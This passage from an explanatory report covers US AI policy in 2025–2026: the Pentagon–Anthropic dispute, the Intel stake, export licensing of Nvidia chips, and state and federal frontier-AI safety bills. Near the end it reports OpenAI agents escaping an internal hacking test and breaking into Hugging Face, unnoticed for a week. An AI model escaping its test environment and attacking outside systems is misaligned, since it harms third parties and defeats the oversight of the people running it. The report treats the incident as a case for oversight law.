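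In early 2026 the sharpest dispute over limits on military AI was between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Anthropic's Claude models were already running on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

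The Pentagon argued that the law already restricts what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. The argument is serious because nobody elected Anthropic's directors, and a commander cannot easily plan around a company that may object halfway through an operation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a public statement on February 26 that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life.

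Amodei was describing something close to what had alarmed Congress in 2003. Congress responded then by refusing the money and restricting the surviving tools by law, but in this dispute the extra limit came from a contract and applied only to one company's models.

When Anthropic would not give way, President Trump told federal agencies on February 27 to stop using its products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. The same day, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks. It accepted all lawful uses but said its contract contained similar protections covering surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's refusal had preserved its own terms for a while but did not keep frontier models out of classified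 military work.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The court gave more weight to the military's control over its AI suppliers during a war than to the financial harm to one company. After that ruling, Anthropic could work for civilian agencies, but the Pentagon could still exclude it from contracts. Both decisions were provisional, and the appeals court had scheduled arguments for May 19, so the situation may have changed since April.

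The courts were deciding only whether the government had treated a supplier lawfully. It is up to Congress to decide whether the military should use AI for surveillance or autonomous attacks. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would write limits on both into law. Unlike Anthropic's contract, such a law would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model.

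## The executive's deals with chip companies

The administration used its power as a customer in its dispute with Anthropic. With chip companies, it has also acted as a part-owner of Intel and as the regulator of Nvidia's sales to China. In both cases the president relied on laws that Congress had passed years earlier, so he went ahead without a new vote.

### How Intel's grants became shares

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to encourage companies to build chip factories in the United States. By 2025 Intel, the largest American maker of advanced processors with its own factories, had won about $11.1 billion in federal awards. It had received $2.2 billion, and another $5.7 billion would follow in stages as it met construction and production targets. The remaining $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

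On August 7, 2025, President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Tan met him four days later. On August 22, Intel announced that the government would take 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company, in return for the $8.9 billion it had awarded but not yet paid. The price came to $20.47 a share on a day when the market price was $24.80, so the government made a profit on paper:

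433.3 million × ($24.80 − $20.47) ≈ $1.9 billion

Trump wrote that he had paid nothing for the shares. He needed no new money, but taxpayers were still paying the $8.9 billion, most of which Congress had provided to get factories built.

The holding gives the government little formal power over Intel. The government has no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant, a right to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share within five years. It can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies. In exchange, the Commerce Department dropped the building targets attached to the unpaid grants, along with its rights to reclaim or share profits from the $2.2 billion already paid. It barred Intel from spending the new money on dividends or share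 buybacks.

This trade weakened oversight. An auditor can check whether a company has met a building target, and an official can withhold the next payment if it hasn't. A passive shareholder that has promised to support management can do neither. Trump has informal influence, as his demand for Tan's resignation showed, but Congress has no way to audit that kind of influence.

#### The legal basis

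The administration relied on the CHIPS Act for authority to make the deal. The law lets the secretary of commerce use contracts, grants and "other transactions" on terms the secretary considers appropriate. That wording is broad enough to make the deal defensible. But Congress had expected Commerce to support manufacturers with grants, loans and loan guarantees, and the law's manufacturing provisions do not mention taking shares in them. In 2022 Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed requiring companies to give the government a stake in return for grants, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

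A court may never settle the question, because Intel agreed to the terms and taxpayers generally cannot sue over how the government spends money.

In 2008, Congress authorized $700 billion to rescue the financial system. The law required the Treasury to obtain warrants from the companies it helped, and it created a special inspector general and an oversight panel to monitor the spending. Congress set up nothing similar for the government's stake in Intel. The public learned the terms from the company's announcement and investor filings.

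#### For and against owning part of Intel

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that taxpayers should get something back for the money. Sanders, who rarely agrees with the administration, supported the stake for the same reason. By the end of 2025, Intel's shares were trading above $35, which would make the full holding worth more than $15 billion. A supporter could add that the United States needs at least one domestic company able to make advanced chips, and that the stake gave lenders and customers reason to believe the government would not let Intel fail.

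Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, called the government's stake in Intel a step towards socialism. A more practical objection is that the government now regulates an industry in which it owns shares. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel while seeking permission to sell chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the administration had no part in the investment, and he may well be right. But a company that depends on the president for licences has an obvious reason to help a business he has publicly called a success. Intel warned investors that the stake could hurt its foreign sales, which made up about three-quarters of its revenue.

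### Loans and further stakes

The administration has used the same approach with smaller companies. In late 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to put up to $150 million of CHIPS Act money into xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chipmaking machines, in return for shares. The Pentagon lent $620 million to Vulcan Elements, which makes rare-earth magnets, and received warrants in the company, while Commerce took a $50 million stake.

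That loan came from the Office of Strategic Capital, which the Pentagon created in 2022 to draw private investment into technologies the military needs. A year later, Congress authorized the office to make loans. In the reconciliation law of July 2025, Congress provided $500 million to support up to $100 billion in loans and guarantees for critical minerals and related technologies.

The difference between those two figures comes from federal accounting. Congress has to appropriate only what the government expects to lose on a loan, while the Treasury supplies the rest and expects to get it back. If officials expect to lose 5% on average, $500 million supports $10 billion of lending. Reaching the full $100 billion would require an expected loss of just 0.5%, which seems optimistic for young companies in risky industries. Officials make these estimates, so if they forecast optimistically,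 they can lend more without asking Congress for more money.

The National Security Investment Fund that the Pentagon proposed for 2027 would go further, because once the fund supported itself financially, Congress could stop it only by passing a new law.

### How chips get permission to leave

The government's influence over Nvidia comes from export licences. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for sensitive goods. A company's application names the product, the quantity and the buyer, and BIS decides together with other agencies. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why officials should make an exception. Approval is much easier to get under case-by-case review, and the executive can switch between the two by issuing a rule.

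The executive branch changed its policy on chips for China repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) covers the tightening of April 2025. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* covers the reversal three months later. Tolomia's *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (2026) describes later guidance on Chinese companies abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), covers the most recent change, in November 2026.

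| Date | Decision by the executive |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) need licences for chips they had designed to stay within earlier limits |
| July 2025 | Sales of those chips, the H20 and MI308, may resume |
| August 2025 | The government is to receive 15% of the revenue |
| December 8, 2025 | Nvidia may sell the much stronger H200, with 25% for the government |
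| January 13, 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces the presumption of denial for H200-class chips |
| May 31, 2026 | Companies with headquarters in China need licences even for chips they use elsewhere |
| November 16, 2026 | An interim rule limits Chinese developers' rental of restricted chips in foreign data centres |

BIS's January rule covers chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores about 15,800 and AMD's MI325X about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the performance limit just above AMD's chip. The H20, which the administration had restricted nine months earlier, scores under 2,400.

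The rule also requires applicants to show that the sale will not reduce the chip supply for American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent U.S. laboratory has tested the product, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

#### Should the chips go at all?

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that it will otherwise build its own. Huang told reporters in December 2025 that restrictions had not slowed Chinese progress and that Chinese customers would not accept weakened chips (The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025)). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* records the related argument that sales could keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, but it also cites the concern that sales supply China with advanced chips it has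 not yet learned to make.

Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, disputed the evidence behind the H200 decision. Officials had reportedly pointed to Huawei's improving chips, but Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick that Huawei had obtained its best chip illegally through shell companies and that its next one would probably be worse (The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). If he is right, the administration relaxed its controls just as they were starting to work. He had earlier proposed letting American companies sell China chips that are no more than slightly better than those it can mass-produce. That standard addresses Huang's point about competition better than a fixed limit, though it depends on good intelligence about Chinese factories.

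### The government's cut

The revenue share raises a separate legal problem, because the Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo, which made it a tax rather than a fee for a service. A 15% share of sales revenue has the same defect, since it rises with the value of the chips sold.

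The 2018 export law also forbids the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application, as former officials told Export Compliance Daily (2025). A BIS official noted that the licences did not list the payment as a condition. That omission might make the payment look voluntary, but it would also leave Congress no published terms to examine.

For the H200, the administration found an approach more likely to hold up in court. Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips, which would pass through the United States for security screening before going to China, so the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff (Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's note, also suggests that the tariff may be a way around the ban on licence fees. A judge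 could still ask whether a charge on goods that enter the country only to leave it is really a tax on exports. But Nvidia, the company with the best grounds to sue, has a reason not to, because it wants the sales.

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, objected that the arrangement makes national security negotiable for the right fee. A payment to the Treasury doesn't reduce the danger of selling a chip to China, and the government has little reason to control a chip that is harmless. The payment also gives the executive a financial interest in approving sales.

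### What the licensing records revealed

The export law requires the Commerce Department to give licence information to the chair or senior minority member of the relevant committees when either asks, as Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Warren pointed out in a request. But members must ordinarily keep the information confidential, and the law gives them no vote on a licence.

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, changed his position on this issue considerably. In December 2025 he defended the H200 decision after a private conversation with Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, but said he could not disclose the details of the conversation (Fox News' *Trump's green light for Nvidia sales to China sparks alarm*). That same month he introduced a bill to give Congress a say in such sales. Mast published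 the licensing records on November 19, 2026, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

Nvidia and AMD applied to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, and Commerce approved 879,868, about 26%. The approvals were large by Chinese standards, since Tom's Hardware had put the expected 2025 output of the Ascend 910B, a leading Huawei chip, at 200,000. But the records listed the orders as not shipped (Mathur 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). In July, Kessler told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). American caution may not be the main reason so few chips shipped, because Beijing was also deciding whether to let its companies buy the H200.

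Critics focused mainly on who the buyers were. Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that such companies accounted for more than 30% of the total. The figure is accurate for the list as it stood in November. However, *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, notes that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June, after the period the records cover. Only Tencent, with about 17% of the total, was on the list when Commerce approved the sales, though officials had had over a year's notice of the Pentagon's view of it.

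The committee also found that the companies themselves rated the risk of diversion, meaning that chips end up with someone other than the approved buyer, and rated it "low" in every application. According to RedState, *New York Times* reporters visited the listed offices of two companies named as installers and found them empty. BIS had told exporters in May 2025 to look for warning signs that included empty offices. The weakness is practical, since an agency that relies on the seller's account of the buyer needs enough staff to check it.

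### The Nvidia scandal and the hearings

Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, was a large Nvidia customer that investigators suspected of helping to smuggle chips to China.

The allegations remain unproven. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had not decided whether Alice Huang was a spy (Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026)). China has denied that she was, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Jensen Huang testified that he did not believe she was an agent and that he had never given her confidential information.

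According to the *Times*, Commerce agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Commerce says it handled the matter properly. On November 23, 2026, almost four weeks after the *Times* report, it added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its register of foreign companies that need special permission to buy American technology. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia shares associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

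On December 3, 2025, Huang met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors. Eight days later, Warren called for him and Lutnick to testify. The Commerce Department then issued its H200 rule and approved the sales, though neither had appeared publicly before the committee to discuss the decision. Huang testified there on December 3, 2026.

Two House committees had questioned Huang in private on December 1. Mast complained that Huang most often answered that he did not recall or did not know, and lawmakers said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contradicted him the next day (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). In public, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (The Straits Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*). He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted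 chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

Not every accusation at the hearing was well supported. Warren said Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China", according to the automatic transcript in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). If she meant the newly published licences, she was treating approvals as sales and including another company's approvals in Nvidia's total.

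The hearings led to further action by senators. The committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, announced that he would demand that Nvidia preserve its documents. WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing* reports that senators of both parties voted to subpoena Lutnick if he fails to appear on December 17. It describes that session as public, but KIOS expects it to be closed. The Justice Department has also sent Nvidia subpoenas, though a person familiar with the matter told KIOS that the company is not a target.

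Republicans led all of this while their party held the White House, so a congressional majority does not always protect its president. But they acted a year after the decision they were investigating, and only after newspapers had reported the story.

### Three bills in the defence package

Congress had already come close to acting in 2025. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House support, and Congress dropped it from that year's defence bill.

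In 2026 three stronger measures got further:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern, and stop Chinese AI companies from using such chips remotely in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then apply the controls to foreign companies.

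In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2 (Roll Call, 2026), despite opposition from within the White House. The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia’s China win* (2026) describes this version as providing oversight in the style of arms sales. The executive notifies Congress of a planned sale, and Congress can block it by passing a joint resolution. This power is limited because the president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way.

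A ban written into law would be much stronger, because a president who wanted to sell the chips would need Congress to change the law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the later version would block chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues describe the revised ban as permanent. The length matters a great deal because the choice could return to the executive once a temporary ban expired. A limit at the Blackwell level might also leave the H200 decision in place.

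On December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, Scott gave the last approval needed to attach all three bills to the annual defence authorization bill. By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to include them but had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. A defence authorization bill has become law every year for more than half a century, so this one is likely to pass, though the White House could still press for changes. Chip equipment makers had already won one concession that would let them service restricted machines in China with American permission. An earlier draft would have banned such servicing.

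Public pressure also changed what Nvidia said about tracking chips. The company and others in its industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30, three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its location software. Huang still told senators that it was difficult, if not impossible, to know exactly where all of Nvidia's chips end up.

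### Holding back a rival

All three bills would restrain China's AI development, but none would slow the United States. A chip that Nvidia cannot sell to Tencent can go to an American data centre instead. Banks's earlier bill was meant to redirect chips this way, and the January rule also protects American supply. The Intel stake also promotes investment. Scott opened the hearing by telling senators that "sitting this race out is not an option". Warren said she wanted to rein in unlimited AI development, but treated that as a separate fight for the next Congress.

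Export controls hurt a few companies and foreigners who cannot vote, and a senator can support them as a way to beat China. Limits on training AI in the United States would affect far more investors and workers at home, and opponents would say that such limits help China. The 42 to 2 vote is therefore weak evidence of whether Congress would ever slow American AI.

Limiting a rival's AI development can still make it easier for a country to limit its own. Amodei wants tighter chip controls because a larger lead would give American companies time for safety work, but the three bills do not require anyone to use the time that way. Tracking chips might help more directly, since two governments that agreed to limit AI training would need to know where each other's chips are. The Chip Security Act covers only chips that leave the United States, so such an agreement would also require Americans to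 accept tracking at home.

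## Congress, the states and safety law for frontier models

The chip bills would limit what a foreign rival can buy, but rules for American developers have made much less progress. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law requiring a company to test a frontier model, report an accident or stop training. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on some of these matters, so federal policymakers were debating both what the federal rules should be and whether the states could keep theirs.

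### Trying to stop the states

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 reconciliation bill. Provisions in such a bill have to affect the budget, so the Senate version tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once he knew he would lose.

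President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving "non-deployment" funding under the federal broadband programme that Congress created in 2021. This is the money a state has left after paying for its networks.

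A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and conditions on federal grants. The grant conditions are open to legal challenge. Congress may attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly, but it had attached no AI condition to this programme, and the Senate had just voted to remove a proposed one. The threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can still influence state legislators long before a court rules.

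In Utah, a letter from the White House was enough to stop a state AI safety bill. The bill, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia still went on to beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

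The industry's argument for a single national rule is mainly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most of those laws have nothing to do with frontier models. CCIA estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on its forecast of how much state laws slow adoption.

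### What three states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and report on each new model when they release it. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. A company can be fined up to $1 million for a violation of the law.

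New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent third-party audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies as its main difference from the other two.

These laws work mostly through disclosure. A developer in California must explain how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but no state official has to approve the decision. The laws still have effects well beyond their own states, because anyone can read the safety framework a company publishes for California.

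### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered Democrats binding federal safety rules in exchange for the limits on state rules that Republicans wanted. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preempting state rules, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities had helped persuade her.

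The safety rules became a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. Its original sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as filed in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts developers into three tiers. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

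| Tier | Test | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor each year; register; report risks from internal use |
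| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system. The secretary of commerce would choose this official without the Senate confirmation vote that most posts of that rank require. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

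#### Two kinds of audit

The yearly compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own published framework. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements.

The very large developers would also face a stricter examination by an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by Commerce. The IVO would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would report to Commerce and the company at the same time, so the company could not get the report softened first. The company would choose and pay the IVO, as companies do with financial auditors, which would give the IVO a reason to please the company. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules, the threat of losing the licence, and a yearly review of the market by the Government Accountability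 Office.

An IVO would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that as a material risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, through certain routes such as weapons assistance or loss of control. To take an invented example, suppose a model should produce $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage:

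1% × $2 trillion = $20 billion

On a simple reading, the model passes because $50 billion is more than $20 billion, but many people would refuse that gamble, especially if the company's customers got the benefits and everyone else bore the damage. The bill leaves those judgements to the IVOs and Commerce's rules.

The first assessments might not take place until about eighteen months after Congress passed the bill. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the date it licensed the first IVO with room for clients.

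#### Incident reports

A developer would have to report a critical safety incident to Commerce within 72 hours. The term covers stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Violations could cost $1 million a day. Large developers would also have to send Commerce a summary of the risks from models they use only internally, normally every three months. Congress might otherwise not learn about those models, because they are not released publicly.

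State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports, but Congress would get only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2028. A committee that wanted to know what had happened at a particular company would still have to request the information or subpoena it.

#### The power to stop a model

Section 8, the bill's strongest restraint, would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

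1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. It lasts up to 45 days.
2. The company has ten days to request a hearing, where the government must justify the order. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The secretary may then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days and needs a fresh finding for each renewal.

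One provisional and one final order could together stop a model for up to 135 days. Congress would receive each order within three days. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

A secretary could abuse this power by using an emergency order to punish a critic, as a judge found the government had probably done to Anthropic. The bill's time limits and hearings help, but no court could review a provisional order on its merits until a final one replaced it. The exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the law or to the secretary's authority under it, so a company that said a particular order was retaliation might have to wait for the final order before a court could hear its claim.

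The opposite danger is that the secretary does nothing. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary does not have to act. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on these grounds. That would help developers, because the government might otherwise use legally doubtful powers, never designed for frontier AI, without giving the company due process, which the Institute for Law & AI had called a serious problem. But if the secretary refused to use section 8, no other federal official could restrict the model on these grounds under a different law.

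#### What happens to the state laws

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, despite the word "new". States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

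The June draft's preemption of state law would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Even so, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill would preempt fewer kinds of state law, but with no expiry date.

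It would also take effect before the federal rules were ready. The state reporting duties would end at once, while Commerce would have 180 days to set up its own reporting system and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready.

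On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new version of the bill that would preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that it would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The bill could then lose its Republican support, because Republicans were accepting the safety rules in exchange for preemption of state laws.

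### Other ways to stop a developer

On the day Obernolte and Trahan filed their bill, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents.

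Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban the development or deployment of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A system that someone could easily modify to reach that level would also count. Some people would say that current models already qualify and others that none comes close, so a court might have to decide which systems the ban covers.

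| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than $100 million of training computation and at least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year | What the system can do |
| Who stops development or use | Secretary of commerce | Department of Homeland Security | Congress, through the law itself |
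| When | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | After a covered incident | As soon as the law applies |
| If officials do nothing | Work continues | Work continues | The pause continues |

The last row matters most. Under the FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills, a slow or reluctant government leaves developers free to continue. Sanders and Casar would reverse that, giving companies a strong reason to want a working regulator. But a hostile president or Congress could also prolong the pause for years by refusing to set one up.

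A fourth proposal, the American AI Security Act, would require government review of models before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days to review them, or 60 with an extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model, so the review would become a formality if the agency didn't have enough staff.

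### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed its role two days before members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited the escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Much of the act had been public since June, so the idea for it predated the attack, but the attack gave its sponsors a better argument.

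The Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to this incident, which began in a test with a model OpenAI had not released. The act covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Read literally, its earnings test would also exclude any brand-new model, because that model earned nothing the year before.

The FRONTIER Act fits better, because it covers internal use and counts loss of control as an incident even during a test. But it might not have led to earlier disclosure. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI didn't work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. The bill's 72-hour reporting deadline would have started then, and OpenAI disclosed the breach within that time. A reporting deadline does little when a company takes a week to notice what its agents are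 doing, so the bill's outside assessments of risk monitoring might help more.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. In November, a group of House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. After an incident, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what went wrong and tell Congress. It has no subpoena power, so it will depend on companies to share information voluntarily.

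### Why the bills did not reach the floor

Eleven bills from the June package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. This is partly because the House divides its work among committees. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight of them, because it covered topics from research funding to teacher training. Obernolte and Trahan split the package up so that no committee had to wait for the others.

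Splitting the legislation worked for the easier parts. The FRONTIER Act, the hardest part, went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November. He wanted to rejoin the pieces for a floor vote in December, so the FRONTIER Act was partly holding up the bills that had already cleared committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

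Committee approval doesn't guarantee a vote either, because the Speaker largely controls the House schedule. On September 16, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. The same day, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan announced an appeal to House leaders in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Members can force a vote against the Speaker's wishes only if they collect 218 signatures. The White House had also been sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That scepticism gave Republican leaders little reason to hurry.

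In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted the House to pass it before January, when unfinished bills expire and have to be reintroduced.

### What the companies stopped themselves

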